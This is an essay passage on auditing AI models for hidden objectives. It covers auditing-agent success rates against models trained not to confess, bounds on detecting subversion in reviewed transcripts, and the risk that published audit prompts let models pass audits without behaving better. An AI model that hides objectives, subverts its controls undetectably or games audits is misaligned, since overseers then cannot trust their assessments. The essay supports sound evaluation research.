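An auditing agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 was allowed 25,000 tokens of output and ten guesses per investigation. It named the planted behaviour in 22.2% of runs on the hardest of four types of model, averaged over 14 behaviours and 13 sets of tools. Researchers had trained these models not to confess. The agent was told that every model had a planted behaviour, so the test did not measure a false positive rate.

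The original sentence may also be true of other auditors, but results from one small model don't establish that. The results also measure whether an agent could name a behaviour, and an agent that couldn't might still have correctly answered "hidden".

The percentage should also have a margin of error. If each of the 14 behaviours counts as one trial, the true rate for similar behaviours could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 51%. The uncertainty is probably smaller than that, but the published average alone doesn't show how much smaller.

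### When an audit finds nothing

Apollo Research's pilot will assess four claims, which Mowshowitz quotes from OpenAI's announcement: that training did not encourage subversion, that strong tests do not elicit it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that "reasoning behind subversion would be detectable". The last claim closely resembles the claim that an audit would detect a hidden objective.

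The claim about internal use depends partly on the one about detectability. Suppose reviewers search N randomly chosen transcripts and find no attempts at subversion. If they would notice each attempt with probability t, they can conclude with 95% confidence that attempts occur in fewer than about

3 / (tN)

of transcripts. With a million transcripts and t = 0.8, the limit is about four in a million. With t = 0.1, it is 30 in a million. If models can subvert their controls without leaving any visible sign, t is close to zero and even a million transcripts show almost nothing.

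To measure t, someone has to mix known attempts into ordinary transcripts and count how many the reviewers find. The reviewers also need enough time to check false alarms. At the 5% false positive rate Hall and Thompson used in their tests of AI readers, a million harmless transcripts would produce about 50,000 false alarms.

### The costs of fuller disclosure

Publishing audit prompts makes it easier to train a model to pass the audit. This can happen by accident if the prompts end up in later models' training data. A model trained on the prompts may then do well on them without behaving better elsewhere. Models with a deliberately planted hidden behaviour also become less useful as tests once human auditors have read about that behaviour.

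Publishing a test also has benefits. OpenAI released data and code from its tests of how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour by reading a model's reasoning, so that researchers can build on the tests and other developers can report their own results. Some of the tests rely on private or restricted data.

A developer can reduce the risk by publishing the method and keeping some prompts secret, as Kerckhoffs allowed a cipher to have a secret key. It can then compare a model's results on the published and secret prompts. If the two sets are similarly difficult and the model does much better on the published one, it has probably learned to pass those prompts in particular. This doesn't help if a red team can defeat the method without knowing the prompts. In that case, the claim should exclude red teams that know the method.

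Precise figures can also give readers false confidence. As the sixth section explained, the chance that a model is safe if it passes depends on how common hidden objectives are, which nobody knows. A reader might still take an advantage of 0.85 to mean that the chance is 85%. The advantage also covers only the kinds of hidden objective that the red team planted.

Assessors can make this mistake less likely by publishing their working conditions and the gaps in their assessment along with the result. Transluce plans to document its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. Apollo Research's two reports will include the questions it could not assess.
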